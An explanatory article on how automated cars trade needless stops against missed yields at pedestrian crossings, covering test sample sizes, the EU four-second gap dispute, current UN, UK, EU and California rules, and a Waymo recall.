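A developer needs about 100 bystander approaches per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in needless stops from 20% to 7%. Having the same chance of detecting a rise in missed yields from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 approaches per version with somebody entitled to cross. A developer who stops testing as soon as the benefit is clear will therefore usually stop long before the test could detect a rise in missed yields. Developers should base the number of approaches on missed yields, the rarer and more dangerous error.

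Running both versions on the same recorded or simulated scenes makes the comparison more precise, since engineers can examine each scene where the versions behaved differently. However, the people in a recording can't respond to a car that brakes earlier or later than the original one did.

The delay rows also matter for a version that slows early. If it slowed to 25 km/h for all 700 bystanders and stopped for none, it would make no needless stops, but at 2.9 s per slowdown the car would lose 34 minutes, more than with version A. Including the traffic behind, the total delay would be about 70 vehicle-minutes, far less than A's 184. The best version can therefore depend on how busy the street is and on whose delay the developer counts.

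### The dispute over a fixed four-second gap

A requirement can make cars too hesitant. In an early draft of the EU regulation, an automated car could turn across oncoming traffic, or cross a road with priority, only if the vehicles with priority were at least 4 s from the point where the paths met. Elli and Weast (2021), in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements*, argued that this would stop cars from making routine turns in dense city traffic. The analysis does not cover any clause on pedestrians, but it addresses the same problem of a safety margin that makes a car wait too long.

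At 30 km/h, an oncoming vehicle covers about 33 m in 4 s, and gaps that long are uncommon in heavy traffic. Elli and Weast proposed a minimum time that depends on the other vehicle's speed *v*, its braking β and its driver's reaction time ρ:

$$\mathrm{TTC} \ge \frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho$$

TTC, or time to collision, is here the time until the other vehicle reaches the meeting point at its current speed. The minimum TTC gives the other driver just enough distance to stop. With β at 6 m/s² and ρ at 1 s, the minimum at 30 km/h is 1.7 s, or about 14 m.

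They found a similar problem in the draft's rule for changing lanes, where the fixed 4 s limit was too strict in some situations and too lax in others. A car doing 20 km/h would have needed a gap of 33 m to move in front of one doing 50 km/h. But if both cars were travelling at the same speed, the 4 s rule on its own required no gap at all, because the time to collision depends on the difference in speed.

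Elli worked for Intel, and Weast was both an Intel Fellow and a vice president at Mobileye. Their formulas come from Mobileye's responsibility-sensitive safety model, which they recommended to the regulators. Both companies stood to gain from rules that let automated cars drive more assertively, and Mobileye also stood to gain from rules based on its model. These interests are a reason to look closely at the assumed values, though they don't affect the arithmetic, which anyone can check.

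Braking at 6 m/s² is close to an emergency stop. Elli and Weast wrote that their rule would spare the driver with priority from unwanted braking, but this holds only if the turning car clears the other vehicle's path in time. If the turn takes 3 s and the other vehicle is 1.7 s away, its driver has to brake. The shorter gap therefore reduces the automated car's waiting partly by making other drivers slow down.

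By July 2021, the European Commission's new draft, *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021), had replaced the fixed 4 s for merging with a formula like the one Elli and Weast proposed, but with gentler braking of 3 m/s². Their paper was dated a month earlier and may have contributed, but the draft also carries comments from governments, manufacturers and public transport operators, so the timing alone doesn't show who persuaded the Commission.

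The regulation as adopted in 2022 assumes braking of 3 m/s² and a reaction time of 1.5 s for crossing traffic too. It uses the same variables as the formula by Elli and Weast. If it combines them in the same way, the required gaps are:

| Speed of the vehicle with priority | Early draft, fixed 4 s | Elli and Weast | Adopted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 33 m | 14 m (1.7 s) | 24 m (2.9 s) |
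| 50 km/h | 56 m | 30 m (2.2 s) | 53 m (3.8 s) |
| 70 km/h | 78 m | 51 m (2.6 s) | 92 m (4.7 s) |

The adopted values help most in slow traffic. At 50 km/h they are hardly more permissive than the early draft, and above 54 km/h they are stricter. The regulation also starts from the principle that traffic with priority should not have to slow down, and it allows the shorter crossing gap only if traffic is dense enough to justify it. This is sensible because a car on a quiet road will soon get a longer gap anyway.

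### Current rules on safety and traffic flow

Regulators increasingly define safety by comparison with a good human driver. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists it as number 185. According to the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the draft required driverless systems to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver" and, if adopted, was expected to come into force in early 2027.

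That UK document is a consultation on the safety principles that ministers must consider under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 when they authorise a self-driving vehicle. The draft principles set nearly the same standard, the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The EU regulation compares the overall risk with that of manually driven vehicles in similar services and requires the system to give "the highest priority to the protection of human life".

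The rules differ more on traffic flow. The EU regulation requires an automated vehicle to put safety first while adapting to surrounding traffic, for example by "avoiding disruption to the flow of traffic". Tests must confirm that the vehicle does this, but the regulation's example of disruption is a vehicle that blocks the lane by making too many fallback stops. A car that hesitates at every crossing arguably breaks the same requirement, though the regulation sets no limit on the number of stops or seconds of delay.

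GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises guidance the UK proposed in April 2026 on the draft UN regulation's paragraph about unreasonable disruption to traffic. Under the proposal, a vehicle could still use a slip road, slow for traffic lights or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even though others have to adapt their speed. These examples allow for ordinary caution, but they leave open whether it is reasonable to stop for somebody who is only standing near a crossing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists a fuller guidance document for discussion in September 2026.

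None of the ten draft UK principles mentions traffic flow. Under the closest ones, vehicles should behave predictably, drive smoothly, and follow traffic laws and the Highway Code. The Code's "should" rule on people waiting at zebra crossings would therefore count in an authorisation, which makes missed yields easier to object to than needless stops. But the UK government also proposes to judge vehicles on their behaviour as well as accident figures, and British officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. An assessor in the car can see when it stops needlessly. The consultation includes one warning that human drivers might drive more aggressively around automated vehicles they found too cautious.

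California's new rules focus on enforcement. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the department can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in certain weather when public safety requires it. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that since 1 July 2026, police officers who see an apparent traffic violation have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, which the manufacturer must answer within 72 hours. An officer can easily recognise a car driving past somebody on a crosswalk, but would find it much harder to tell from the street whether a stop was needless. Officers will therefore probably issue more notices for failures to stop than for needless stops. A company that adjusted its software only to reduce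 notices would have a reason to make its cars stop more.

### How close the official tests come to pairs

The EU regulation already pairs tests for lane changes, with one in which the manoeuvre is possible and another in which an approaching vehicle makes it impossible. For crossings, it requires tests with and without pedestrians or cyclists approaching or on the road. These would catch a car that stopped at every empty crossing, but a car that stopped for anybody near a crossing could pass, because the minimum list of tests has no scene with a bystander.

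The regulation's list of situations for manufacturers to consider includes pedestrians walking on the pavement as well as pedestrians crossing. But its example list of correct responses covers only those who cross, for whom the car should yield, slow down or stop. Adding "continue" as the response to somebody walking along the pavement would make the regulation cover needless stops. The approval authority can also request extra scenes within the vehicle's operating conditions, so it could add one with a bystander without a change in the law.

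The collision requirement for pedestrians is much more precise, but a vehicle can't violate any of its limits by stopping too often. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a visible pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h, which is slightly slower than the average walking speed on zebra crossings. If a faster pedestrian makes a collision unavoidable, the vehicle may switch to reducing the harm only if the manufacturer can show that this is safer. If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the vehicle must cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

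The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) goes further for cars that park themselves, which must avoid any negative effect on safety and traffic flow. In one test, the car has to stop for an object in its path and continue once the path is clear. In another, the object is beside the path, and the car has to react "proportionately" and adapt its speed. However, the second test allows for the car having stopped, so a stop is not an automatic failure. Both tests apply only in parking areas, at no more than 30 km/h.

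The UN regulation leaves more to the manufacturer. A meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as relying more on safety management, a structured safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-fail tests. Paired results could form part of that safety case. The manufacturer can choose scenes that suit its vehicle and streets, which a fixed international test could not allow, but it can also leave out scenes with bystanders unless the authority asks for them.

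### Robotaxis after a software change

An operator can change how its whole fleet behaves with one update, so both error rates can shift in every city at once. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reported in November 2026 that Waymo was using software to correct how its cars handled closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic. California had already banned the cars from its freeways after several incidents, including one where a Waymo tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock.

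At the intersections in this recall, the car has to respond to a person standing in the road, and the right response depends on that person's gesture. The recall is therefore relevant even though it does not concern ordinary pedestrian crossings. A more cautious car might obey more signals to stop but also stay put when an officer waves it on. Hogan gives no rate for either error before or after the update, so we can't tell from the report whether the update reduced one error but increased the other.

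Crash statistics don't show how often automated cars stop needlessly or fail to yield. Waymo's low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians is strong evidence that its cars seldom hurt people, but most missed yields injure nobody, because the pedestrian waits or steps back. A collection of incidents such as CNN's doesn't show how common either error is.

An operator could measure both with modest effort. In the invented comparison, each version needed about 2,300 approaches with somebody entitled to cross. With the same mix of people, reviewers would have to watch about 7,700 approaches per version to find that many. At one minute each, two versions would take about 260 hours. If missed yields were ten times rarer, the review would take roughly 2,600 hours, which is still little for a company about to change how thousands of cars respond to pedestrians.
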